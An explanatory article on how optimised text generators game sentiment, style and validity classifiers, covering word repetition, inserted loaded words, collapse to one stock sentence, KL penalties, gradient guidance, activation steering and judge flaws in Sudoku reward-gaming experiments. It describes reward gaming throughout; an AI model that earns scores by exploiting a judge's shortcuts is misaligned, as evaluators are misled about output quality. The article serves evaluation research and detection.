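# How generated text games sentiment and style classifiers, and how evaluators can detect it

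## What it means for text to game an attribute classifier

Controllable generation means producing text that has a requested attribute, such as positive sentiment, a topic or a formal style. For example, a user might ask a language model for a positive continuation of "The restaurant on the corner" and get "has the best noodles in town". Text style transfer starts from an existing text and changes the attribute while keeping the content. *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the informal "Gotta go ASAP", which a formality system should turn into "We have to leave as soon as we can." "Style" is a loose term here, because the survey classifies sentiment as a content preference but also calls it the most popular transfer task.

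Researchers have tried many ways of controlling the attributes of generated text. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), an early example, steered a pretrained model with either a list of words or a one-layer classifier trained on movie reviews. Other methods train the model with reinforcement learning or change its internal activations as it generates text (activation steering). With any of these methods, someone then has to check whether the output has the intended attribute.

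Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, build that check into the definition of the task. They assume a classifier that gives each finished text x a probability p(s | x) of having the attribute s. Controllable generation then means sampling from the language model's own distribution, conditional on s:

p(x | s) ∝ p(x) · p(s | x)

The factor p(x) is the probability that the unmodified model would write x, and it is higher for ordinary language. The attribute enters the formula only through p(s | x), so any text that the classifier rates highly counts as having the attribute. A method that neglects p(x) can produce text that nobody would write.

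### The two kinds of judge

A judge is any automatic system that scores the attribute. For most of the field's history, it was a trained classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples, such as positive and negative reviews, and outputs a probability for each label. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) used a typical evaluation. It had its system continue 10,000 prompts taken from web text, ran an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier over the results, and reported the share classified as having the target sentiment as "correctness".

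The other kind of judge is a language model that scores text against a rubric. The sentiment rubric in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?* (2024) runs from 1, for a sentence that keeps its original sentiment entirely, to 5, for one whose sentiment has flipped completely. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, Wu, Arora and colleagues had a model give each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates a requested concept, with separate scores for fluency and for following the instruction.

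Evaluators use human raters, but only on small samples. Jin and colleagues report that most studies had two annotators rate about 100 outputs for each direction of transfer. They write that automatic scoring is cheap, repeatable and easy to scale, whereas human ratings are subjective and hard to compare across studies. Scale matters in set-ups like AxBench, which has 500 concepts, ten instructions for each concept and 14 steering strengths, or 70,000 outputs for one steering method at one layer of one model.

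Rubrics differ in what they leave out, sometimes on purpose. The concept judge in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) is explicitly instructed to score only whether the concept is present and to disregard grammar, coherence and fluency. This sensibly keeps one quality from affecting the score for another, but a high concept score then doesn't show whether the text is readable. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) has its judge flag broken or severely repetitive output in a separate yes-or-no field.

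### Shortcuts and Goodhart's law

Text games a judge when it earns its score through a shortcut, which is a feature of the text that satisfies the judge without giving readers what the attribute was meant to stand for. Gaming doesn't imply intent, since an optimiser can produce such text without ever having represented the idea of a judge. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) also distinguishes gaming, which leaves the judge working as built, from tampering, in which a system alters the reward itself, for instance by running code that rewrites it.

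Goodhart's law, in its familiar form, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*). Here the measure, or proxy, is the judge's score. The goal is text that a reader would recognise as positive, formal or on topic, and would also accept as a piece of writing. In style transfer, the text must also keep the meaning of the original.

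*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant that splits Goodhart's law into four variants, two of which closely fit the gaming of attribute classifiers. In the extremal variant, the relation between proxy and goal changes at the extremes. A review with one "great" in it is more likely to be positive than a review with none, but a review with forty isn't necessarily glowing. In the causal variant, the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Liking a dinner leads people to write "great", but adding the word to the start of a complaint doesn't make it a positive review.

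The harm from optimisation depends on how large the judge's errors can be. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the gap between proxy and goal is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare, and show that optimising the proxy then leads to overoptimisation. A judge that is accurate on average can still make a few such errors, and optimisation is an effective way to find them.

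### Repetition, insertion and the stock sentence

Shortcuts of this kind take three main forms. The crudest is to repeat attribute words, which by themselves raise the classifier's score. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, used several methods to train GPT-2 against a classifier for "very positive" text. One method, the basic reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE, trained the model only to satisfy the classifier. The resulting model produced "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance" and "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality", both of which the classifier accepted as very positive.

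Insertion is harder to spot, because most of the sentence stays fluent. In *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020) trained GPT-2 to flip the sentiment of Yelp reviews. When they left out their fluency reward and a second network that penalised unnatural output, the system found what they call a trivial solution, putting one strongly loaded word at the front and leaving the rest of the sentence almost unchanged. A related version, rewarded for overlap with the source sentence, wrote "great a frozen patty cooked like a home one". The trivial solution had a transfer accuracy of 95.2 percent, as measured by the classifier. When Liu and colleagues deleted the first word of every output by hand, the accuracy fell to 58.4 percent.

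The loaded word can also replace another word instead of preceding it. *Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018) reports that a generator trained only on a classifier's signal sometimes replaced neutral words with sentiment words. The loaded word doesn't have to express sentiment. In the Amazon reviews that Liu and colleagues used, "phone" appeared mostly in positive reviews, so it was an attribute word for the classifier. Their system learned to replace other nouns with it, turning a complaint about jeans into a complaint about phones.

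The remaining form is to give the same answer for every input. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators*, warned that a transfer system could collapse to the single word "good" for every negative review and "bad" for every positive one, so they did not evaluate on sentiment alone. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, the repeated outputs were full sentences. One of their comparison methods rewarded text both for passing the "very positive" classifier and for being probable under the original GPT-2. All 10,000 samples from it were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" Another method used a KL penalty, which discourages moving the output distribution away from that of the original model. It produced the same sentence 4,418 times and a second one 3,560 times, so two sentences made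 up about 80 percent of its output.

That sentence is grammatical, somewhat warm, and quite likely to appear on a news site, so a person who read a single sample would pass it. The fault is visible only across samples, so a measure of repetition within one text will miss it. Khalifa and colleagues remark that perfect scores are trivial to achieve if quality and variety don't matter, because the system need only generate one sentence that satisfies the constraint.

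### A toy classifier

A very small sentiment classifier can reproduce all of this. One such classifier could give "great" a weight of 1.5, "delicious" 1.2, "slow" −0.8 and every other word zero. It scores a text by adding up the weights of its words, counting each occurrence, and putting the sum, z, through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. There is no bias term, so a text without any of the three words scores 0.5. A score above 0.5 counts as positive.

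| Text | Sum of weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was great | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| great great great great | 6.0 | 0.998 |
| delicious but the service was slow | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| the service was slow | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| great the service was slow | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| The soup was not great | 1.5 | 0.82 |

A classifier like this is called a bag-of-words model because it counts words and ignores their order. Each additional "great" adds 1.5 to the sum, no matter how many there are already, which multiplies the odds of the positive label by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The word "not" has no weight, so the last line of the table gets the same score as the first.

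Repeating "great" therefore scores higher than every ordinary sentence in the table. Adding a single "great" to the front of the complaint about the service raises its score from 0.31 to 0.67, above the threshold for a positive label, though the text still makes the same complaint. A system that answers every request with "The soup was great" has an accuracy of 100 percent. The most informative of the six texts, about good food and slow service, scores 0.60, lower than the complaint with "great" added. An evaluator who ranked systems by average score would put the one that writes "great" four times at the top.

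### How far real judges are from the toy

Some real judges are nearly the same as the toy. Liu and colleagues measured transfer accuracy with fastText, a fast and widely available classifier. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), which introduced fastText, describes how it averages the features of the words in a text into one representation, and reports results on par with deep networks on several tasks. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) shows that any such classifier with N classes has an exact equivalent that stores only N numbers per word. A judge with two labels, positive and negative, therefore needs two numbers per word. Only the difference between them affects the verdict, which leaves one weight per word, as in the toy.

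If the toy classifier averaged the word weights instead of adding them, "The soup was great" would score 0.59 and "great great great great" would score 0.82. Adding a second "great" to a text that contains only "great" would no longer raise the score, but repetition would still help because each "great" replaces a word that would have lowered the average.

More recent evidence comes from AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that tests both steering and concept detection, which means deciding whether a passage contains a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. One detection method split each passage at the spaces, counted how often each word appeared, and fitted a logistic regression on 144 labelled examples per concept. This is the toy classifier with learned weights and a larger vocabulary. Its mean AUROC was 0.914 across the benchmark's four settings, with 500 concepts in each. The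 best method, which compares a language model's internal activations on passages with and without the concept, reached 0.942. A language model that rated the concept's presence from 0 to 2, the second kind of judge, scored 0.929.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the classifier scores a random passage with the attribute higher than a random passage without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table above, suppose a person labels "The soup was great" and "delicious but the service was slow" as positive, and "the service was slow", with or without "great" in front, as negative. That makes four pairs. The toy classifier ranks three of them correctly, but in the fourth it gives the positive passage 0.60 and the negative one 0.67, so its AUROC is 0.75. The word counter in AxBench would rank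 about 91 pairs in 100 correctly.

That figure probably overstates how well word counting works. Wu and colleagues say that their word counter exploits statistical biases in machine-written text. A commercial model wrote the passages that contain the concept, while the smaller model under test wrote the ordinary negatives, so some of the learned weights may reflect which model wrote a passage rather than whether it contains the concept. Many of the concepts are also close to single words. However, the test set included hard negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense, and these should be especially difficult for a word counter. AUROC here also measures only how well a detector ranks passages that nobody has optimised against it.

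Word weights can also steer generation. Weng and colleagues guided GPT-2 Large away from toxic language with a classifier that only multiplies together one weight per token, and lowered the average maximum toxicity of its continuations from 0.385 to 0.187. GeDi and FUDGE, two older methods with neural guides, reached 0.363 and 0.302. Part of the improvement came from a more exact way of estimating how a sentence is likely to continue. In the same experiments, a neural classifier matched the toxicity scores clearly better than the word weights did, which suggests that toxicity depends mostly, but not entirely, on which words occur.

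A classifier that takes context into account can also be gamed. Liu and colleagues scored their Amazon outputs with a second classifier, which they had fine-tuned from BERT, a neural network that processes words in context. The system that swapped in "phone" scored 70.4 percent, their proper system scored 57.6 percent, and rewrites by people scored 51.3 percent.

### When attribute words are legitimate

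A classifier learns to give "great" a positive weight because real positive reviews use the word, and a system that wrote positive reviews without ever using it would be unusual. The presence of attribute words in an output therefore does not prove gaming. Neither does an increase in their number, because successful control of sentiment would also produce one.

Liu and colleagues report two rewrites of the source sentence "just a frozen patty cooked like a home one". The version of their system that gamed the judge wrote "great a frozen patty cooked like a home one", while their final system wrote "just a great patty cooked like a home one". Both outputs contain "great" once, and the toy classifier gives both 0.82, but the word describes the patty only in the second. Removing the first word from each Yelp output lowered the final system's score from 94.2 to 88.2 percent, compared with a 37-point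 drop for the version that gamed the judge.

Genuine rewrites don't always score well either. On the same Yelp data, the classifier counted only 70.7 percent of the rewrites by people as successful, about 25 percentage points below the system that added a word to the front. People can express positive sentiment too subtly for a word counter to detect. More generally, Jin and colleagues explain that if a classifier is right about 80 percent of the time, perfect rewrites can score only about 80 percent, while a worse system may reach 90 percent by resembling the classifier, including its mistakes.

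## How a generator comes to repeat attribute words

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling procedure uses these probabilities to draw the next token. Any method that makes the text more positive has to raise the probability of some tokens at the expense of others, and attribute words such as "great" are the obvious ones to raise. Using "great" once does no harm, but repetition starts when the method pushes the model just as strongly towards the word after the model has written it.

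Reinforcement learning builds the push toward attribute words into the model's weights. Gradient guidance runs a classifier alongside the model to apply the push at each step, and activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state. Even without any of these methods, language models are more likely to produce a word that has just occurred.

### Reinforcement learning on the classifier's score

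In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, the model π writes a batch of texts. The guiding classifier, meaning the one that the method optimises against, gives each text x a reward r(x). Training then adjusts the model's weights θ:

θ ← θ + η · r(x) · ∇ log π(x)

Here ∇ log π(x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make x more probable, and η is the step size.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so rewarding a text makes every token in it more likely in its context, whether or not that token contributed to the reward. Suppose the classifier labels 20 texts in a batch of 256 as positive. One is about soup, another about a hotel and a third about a film, so "soup", "hotel" and "film" are each reinforced by only one text. Words like "great" appear in many of the 20 and are reinforced in almost every update. The next batch contains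 more of these words, so more texts are labeled positive and the words are reinforced again. The objective is only the average reward, so it doesn't penalize the model for departing from ordinary English.

Khalifa and colleagues point out that, in principle, if the reward is a real number and no two texts tie, the model gets the highest average reward by writing the single best-scoring text every time. They attribute the variety that remains in practice to the networks' limited capacity.

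### What a KL penalty aims for

The usual remedy is a KL penalty. With a as the original model, the objective becomes

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ a)

where E is the average over texts that π writes, and KL(π ‖ a) = E[log(π(x) / a(x))] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π writes texts that a would rarely write. The coefficient β sets the price of doing so.

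The best possible π has an exact formula. Because r(x) equals β · log exp(r(x)/β), both terms fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β · E[log(π(x) / (a(x) · exp(r(x)/β)))]

Now let Z be the sum of a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, and define q(x) = a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z. The values of q add up to 1, so q is a probability distribution, and substituting it gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals q:

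q(x) ∝ a(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Each text keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Halving β squares that factor.

In the toy classifier, each "great" adds 1.5 to the score. Suppose the reward is the summed score, β is 0.25, every other candidate word has a weight of zero, and later steps are ignored. The reward then multiplies the odds that "great" comes next by exp(1.5/0.25), which is e^6 or about 403. If the original model gives "great" a probability of 0.001, the odds become 403 × 0.001/0.999, or about 0.4, so "great" comes next about 29 percent of the time. If earlier repeats have raised the original probability to 0.3, the odds become 403 × 0.3/0.7, or about 173, and "great" comes next more than 99 percent of the time.

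The reward is the same in both cases, but the penalty for writing the word is small in the second because the original model already gives it a high probability.

### Why a repeated word becomes more likely

The figure of 0.3 is assumed for the example, but there is plenty of evidence for the direction of the change. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, which they describe as a positive feedback loop. This happened with the vast majority of the phrases they tried, regardless of length, and even with phrases sampled at random rather than taken from human text.

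Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect more closely in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and random strings of tokens, repeated each sentence 100 times, and recorded the probabilities that a 750-million-parameter model assigned to the tokens. After one earlier occurrence of the sentence, over 90 percent of the token probabilities were higher than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with more repeats, then levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences that were likely to begin with, so a model that is set to generate its likeliest sentences is especially prone to repetition. People rarely repeat a sentence consecutively, and such repeats make up about 0.02 percent of the Wikipedia text used in the study.

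The loop also works for single words, including attribute words. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that it starts even if only one token repeats. The same paper tested models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters by repeating whole sentences ten times. The repeated sentence became much more probable in every model, so size alone does not prevent the loop. The clearest test of a single word is in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), which describes inserting "purple", a word that had not come up before, into the recent output of two speech models. More insertions led the models to say the word more often over the next 20 seconds.

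Xu and colleagues suggest that a model learns to repeat itself as a shortcut. After "I love oranges. I love", "oranges" is a good guess, and names and set phrases do recur in real documents. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and repetition in the output. They also reduced the loops considerably by dropping attention to repeated words during training. The two explanations are compatible, since a model can learn that copying helps predict the next word only from data in which it does.

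Inside the network, copying relies partly on induction heads, components that find an earlier match for the current context and favour whatever followed it. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats these heads as crucial to learning from examples in a prompt, so a developer can't switch them off without impairing that learning. Other components may also contribute to repetition. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that arose naturally with loops induced by showing the model the same sequence twice. The output was identical, but partly different attention heads produced it, and the model was confident from the start only in the natural case.

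Repetition also depends on how the sampler chooses tokens. When Mahaut and Franzon had models continue 16,000 sentence openings by always taking the likeliest token, 82 percent of the continuations contained repetition. Xu and colleagues explain that random sampling prevents many loops because an occasional unlikely token interrupts the pattern. Recent models still loop sometimes. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8 percent of generations contained degenerate text, with rates ranging from 1.9 percent for the DeepSeek family to 10.3 percent for Qwen. Those models were writing without a set topic and outside the usual chat format, so the rates probably overstate what users see.

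Closeness to the original model is therefore an unreliable measure of good writing for a control method. Holtzman and colleagues observe that language models generally score well-formed text highly, but that the highest-scoring long texts are generic and repetitive. A KL penalty penalizes the first few repeats, then penalizes further repeats less and less.

### Rewards that level off

The toy calculation used the summed score, z, as the reward. For a classifier that ends in a logistic function, z is the log-odds of the positive label, and it has no upper limit. A probability does. The toy's score starts at 0.5, goes to 0.82 with one "great", 0.95 with two, 0.989 with three and 0.998 with four, so each extra word earns less. At the same β of 0.25, these are the factors by which the reward multiplies the odds of each successive "great":

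| Occurrence of "great" | Log-odds as reward | Probability as reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 403 | 3.6 |
| Second | 403 | 1.7 |
| Third | 403 | 1.16 |
| Fourth | 403 | 1.03 |

With the probability as reward, the score can only rise from 0.5 to 1, so all the occurrences together can multiply the odds by at most e^2, about 7.4. By the fourth "great" the reward has almost no further effect, and any further repetition comes from the original model's own tendency to repeat itself. If that model gives the word a probability of 0.3, the odds are about 0.44 instead of 173.

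The protection depends on β. At a β of 0.01, the gain of 0.0085 from the fourth "great" still more than doubles the odds, because the penalty for moving away from the original model is so small. With no penalty at all, REINFORCE uses only the reward, so once the reward levels off, there is no pressure to add another "great" or to remove one.

### Four training methods on 17 constraints

Khalifa and colleagues tested such a case, with a reward of 1 if a text met a requirement and 0 if it did not. They started from the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and set 17 requirements. Nine specified a single word, ranging from "US", which GPT-2 produces in about 700 of every 100,000 texts, to rare words such as "amusing", which it produces in 6. Four specified at least one word from a topic list: kitchen, fantasy, politics or computers. The last four required a classifier to label the text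 positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait.

They compared four ways of training:

- REINFORCE, with the 0-or-1 result as its reward.
- REINFORCE with a different reward, a(x) · b(x), where b(x) is 1 for texts that pass and a(x) is their probability under GPT-2.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more cautious reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a KL penalty as derived above.
- Their own method, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), which tries to match a whole target distribution instead of maximising a reward.

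The training curves show the share of texts that passed, the KL divergence from GPT-2, distinct-1 (which falls as words repeat) and Self-BLEU-5 (which rises as samples come to resemble each other). Averaged over the 17 requirements, REINFORCE reached its maximum pass rate very early, but it diverged very far from GPT-2 and had low distinct-1 and very high Self-BLEU-5. REINFORCE with the a(x) · b(x) reward had the highest Self-BLEU-5 of the three comparison methods. PPO with the KL penalty passed slightly more often than GDC, but its output was less varied and its training much less stable. GDC's pass rate rose smoothly but was still below 100 percent at the end. GDC stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity overall.

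An evaluator who looked only at the pass rate would therefore have ranked GDC below PPO and stopped REINFORCE early, declaring it a success.

The samples explain the curves. REINFORCE produced strings of promotional words for "very positive", but its samples for the single word "Wikileaks" are more informative, because one occurrence earns the full reward and a second earns nothing. Yet one sample reads "hacked by Wikileaks from Wikileaks from of Wikileaks from Wikileaks by Wikileaks". The way REINFORCE distributes credit probably causes this repetition. Every rewarded text contains the word, so every update makes it more probable wherever it appeared, and each occurrence makes the next one more likely.

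The two methods that took GPT-2's probabilities into account mostly avoided this babble but had the other kind of collapse. The a(x) · b(x) reward produced the 10,000 identical thank-yous for supporting journalism. Only one text has the highest value of a(x) · b(x), so a generator gets the most reward by writing nothing else. For "very negative" the one text was a notice about a broken video player, and for clickbait it was "Still loading" followed by the alphabet.

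PPO with the KL penalty wrote the journalism sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 for "very positive" and 1,238 times for "positive". Its output lacked variety in this way in 5 of the 17 experiments. The objective is probably not the cause. Under the optimum q, two texts with the same reward keep the ratio that GPT-2 gave them, so a sentence can fill 44 percent of the output only if it already makes up at least that share of GPT-2's passing texts. GDC's samples for the same classifier are varied, which suggests that the sentence's share is far smaller. Training seems to have settled on one sentence that reliably passes, well short of the optimum. A KL penalty in the objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model's output will be varied, and an evaluator has to look at the outputs themselves.

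### Keeping only the texts that pass

GDC's target for requirements like these is

p(x) ∝ a(x) · b(x)

This is GPT-2's distribution with every failing text removed and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. Of all the distributions in which every text passes, it has the smallest KL divergence from GPT-2. With a 0-or-1 reward, the KL-penalised optimum approaches this distribution as β shrinks towards zero, because the weight of passing texts relative to failing ones grows without limit while passing texts keep their proportions to each other.

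GDC uses the same formula that, as a reward, led REINFORCE to produce one sentence 10,000 times. REINFORCE pushes the model toward the text with the highest value, whereas GDC trains it to produce each text in proportion to its value. GDC draws samples from a current version of the model and weights each one by a(x) · b(x) divided by the probability of drawing it. A sentence that the model already writes too often therefore gets a small weight, which counteracts the collapse that reinforcement learning allows.

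For "very positive", GDC produced sentences like "This book is incredibly rich, entertaining, and extremely enjoyable". Khalifa and colleagues picked eight samples at random for that requirement, and five passed. They suspected that a pass rate near 100 percent is hard to reach without memorising text. To test this, they generated a million GPT-2 samples, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them. When the model best predicted held-out samples, only 56 percent of its output contained the word, and higher rates came with overfitting.

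The target includes texts that the classifier passes by mistake, and better training can't fix this. The factor b(x) is 1 for every text the classifier passes, whether or not the text has the desired attribute. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the original model's texts is actually very positive, and that the classifier passes 90 percent of these but also 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 texts, 90 pass correctly and 495 pass by mistake. A model that matched the target perfectly would score 100 percent on the classifier, but about 85 percent of its texts would not be very positive.

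The factor a(x) changes what the mistakes look like. A string of "great"s is improbable under the original GPT-2, so it has little weight, and most of the false positives are ordinary sentences on the wrong subject or in the wrong tone. In Khalifa and colleagues' samples, one GDC text that counts as a success for the kitchen list is about people living in poverty, and another opens with praise of God. The single text that REINFORCE produced 10,000 times for the same list is a web form for entering an email address.

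### Gradient guidance during decoding

Guidance leaves the model's weights alone and intervenes while it writes. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), the intervention acts on the keys and values that a transformer stores for each earlier token and consults when it predicts the next one. Call this store H. Before each new token, PPLM asks how H would have to change for the classifier to see more of the attribute s, and adds a change ΔH, which starts at zero and grows by

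ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(s | H + ΔH)

The gradient g points in the direction that raises the attribute's log-probability fastest, α is the step size, and dividing by a power of the gradient's length keeps the steps manageable. PPLM repeats the update 3 to 10 times, recomputes the next-token probabilities from H + ΔH, samples a token, and then starts again for the following token.

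Two features of this procedure favour repetition. First, when a word list replaces the classifier, log p(s | x) is the logarithm of the total probability that the next token is on the list, and this objective stays the same however many listed words the text already contains. Second, if γ is 1, dividing by the length of g gives every step length α. A trained classifier's log p(s | x) levels off as the text becomes clearly positive, which shrinks g, but the division cancels the protection this would give against repetition.

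The paper says plainly that the updates, left unchecked, quickly produce "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", meaning texts that satisfy the classifier and would convince nobody else. It adds four safeguards:

- A KL term in the update pulls the changed next-token distribution towards the original one. Its weight is 0.01.
- Fusion mixes the two distributions before sampling. Each token's probability becomes proportional to p̃^w · p^(1−w), where p̃ is the guided probability, p is the original one and w lies between 0.8 and 0.95.
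- Reranking generates several samples and keeps the one with the highest attribute score.
- A repetition filter averages distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 for each sample and discards those below a threshold.

Fusion shows how such a brake can fail. Suppose guidance gives "great" a probability of 0.9, the original model gives it 0.001, and w is 0.8. If the other words keep their relative proportions, the fused probability is 0.59. Once repeats have raised the original probability to 0.3, the fused probability rises to 0.83. The KL term has the same weakness because it also compares the guided model with the original model, whose probability for the word has risen with repetition.

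Reranking carries a different risk because it selects samples with the same classifier that guided generation. If the highest-scoring sample exploits the classifier's errors, reranking selects it. The repetition filter is the only one of the four that measures repetition directly, but it checks each text separately, so it would miss a stock sentence repeated across texts.

The PPLM experiments on sentiment separate some of these effects. An external classifier, trained on different film reviews, classified 52.2 percent of plain GPT-2 samples as having the target sentiment. Guidance alone raised this to 64.4 percent, and guidance with reranking and filtering raised it to 78.8 percent. Distinct-2 fell from 0.75 to 0.70 with guidance alone and recovered to 0.77 with the other two steps. Perplexity, usually read as a measure of fluency, hardly changed under guidance alone, from 42.1 to 41.8,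 although human raters found the text clearly less fluent. The guided sample about a chicken dinner is overdone, but an enthusiastic reviewer could have written it: "delicious – wonderfully moist, perfectly delicious, superbly fresh – and perfectly cooked".

Khalifa and colleagues later ran PPLM on similar prompts and got worse cases. One continuation about a potato breaks down into "athe athe athe", and one about a horse describes it as powerful and beautiful, then turns into a row of commas. Neither repeats an attribute word. Pushing the internal state far enough from normal can break the text in ways unrelated to the attribute, and the classifier may still pass the text if the attribute words came early.

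### Activation steering

Steering needs no classifier while the model writes. A common recipe, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse, collects the model's internal activations on texts that show a concept such as joy and on texts that don't. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector v. During generation, the method replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

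h ← h + α · v

where α is now the steering strength. The vector is the same whether the text so far contains no joyful words or twenty.

In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the steering strength α grows, most words belonging to the concept first become more probable, then less. Only the words most strongly tied to the steering direction keep gaining probability, at the expense of the rest. Moderate steering toward joy therefore brings in a range of joyful words, but stronger steering narrows that range to a few.

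For real transformers, a proof covers the limit of large α. These networks rescale their activations to a standard size before computing the output. As α grows, v makes up more of the rescaled activation and h less, so in the limit the next-token probabilities depend on v alone and not on the prompt. The model then draws from the same short list at every step, whatever it has just written. At a strength of 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic", "joyful" and "laughter" for joy, and "terror", "murderous" and "deadly" for evil. Sampling from such a list will produce almost nothing but attribute words, even without the self-reinforcing loop.

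Across eleven models, as steering strength increased, the share of outputs in which a language-model judge detected the concept usually rose along an S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, the most likely token was sometimes a full stop or a dash, which produced broken text without the concept. When strong steering fails, the judge may therefore score the output low or high, depending on which tokens lie closest to the steering vector.

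Other recent work describes repetition that can score well on automated measures. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered models to answer in a particular language and found that strong steering in later layers made the text more repetitive while measured control of the language stayed high. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that automated safety models may score repeated words and phrases as successful steering.

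*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) gives a reason the damage can build up over a text. Each addition may push the activations further, in size or direction, from those the model learned to turn into fluent language, and the shifts accumulate from token to token. The paper proposes rescaling each steered activation to its original size and clamping its component along v to a fixed range. The clamp limits the push from steering, roughly as a levelling-off reward does in training. A third guard, a repetition penalty, lowers the probability of tokens that have already occurred.

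Changing the sampler prevents this repetition less reliably than it prevents ordinary loops. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that sampling randomly instead of always taking the likeliest token did not consistently reduce degenerate output. This fits the limit result, because if steering has already narrowed the candidate tokens to a few attribute words, a random draw will still produce an attribute word.

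Evaluators should also know how often the unsteered model fails at the same task. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a model wrote long fiction by continuing its own output, while steering was meant to make the story follow a set course on the Beaufort wind scale. A language-model judge marked 65 percent of the passages as degenerate under constant steering and 58 percent when the strength adapted to the text. The figure was 50 percent without steering and 44 percent with prompting alone. The judge's definition included drifting plots and lapses into the voice of a chat assistant, so these rates cover more than repetition. The experimenters also built a second vector to steer away from degenerate passages, but applying it throughout gave results indistinguishable from doing nothing.

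## Choosing and testing the judge

A judge usually comes with an accuracy figure, the share of texts in a test set that it labels correctly. Developers normally make the test set by setting aside a random part of the labelled data and training the judge on the rest. The figure therefore predicts how well the judge will label more text of the same kind, such as film reviews written by film-goers, but not how well it will label text from a generator optimised for a high score.

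The clearest evidence comes from *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, in which Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues trained accurate judges and then used reinforcement learning to train generators to score well with them. Several of the experiments used Sudoku, because a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. Each grid was written row by row as a sequence of 81 digits. The generator received the first 36 to 80 digits and had to write the rest. The judge, a neural classifier, estimated the probability that the whole grid was valid, which served as the reward.

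| Flaw in the judge's training data | Test accuracy | Average reward | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 invalid grids, all ending in 7, carried the label "valid" | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Almost every invalid grid had a repeat in its last nine digits | 99.9% | about 0.96 | about 7% |
| Every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

The figures in the middle row cover the first 1,500 training steps. This happened even though all the generators trained under a KL penalty, the usual remedy.

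### Mislabelled examples

In the first experiment, Pang and colleagues trained the judge on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of those labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the training data that ended in 7. The errors mimic those of annotators who consistently misjudge one kind of text, for instance by marking every long answer as good. The judge learned to treat a final 7 as a sign of a valid grid, and it passed all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tested.

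Test accuracy could not reveal this. Only about one test grid in 2,000 ended in 7, and the test set contained the same wrong labels, so passing such a grid counted as correct.

A generator that only imitated the grids labelled valid got 74.7 percent of its outputs right. Under reinforcement learning, about 85 percent of outputs soon ended in 7, compared with 0.1 percent of correct solutions. A test set weights each pattern by how often it appears in the data, while an optimiser weights it by the reward it brings.

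### Accidental correlations

A judge can also learn the wrong rule from correct labels. In the second experiment, every label was correct, but a repeat among the last nine digits was such a good sign of an invalid grid that training put little pressure on the judge to learn anything else. The generator learned to avoid repeats there. Of its outputs without such a repeat, 92.8 percent were still invalid, and these invalid grids earned an average reward of 0.98.

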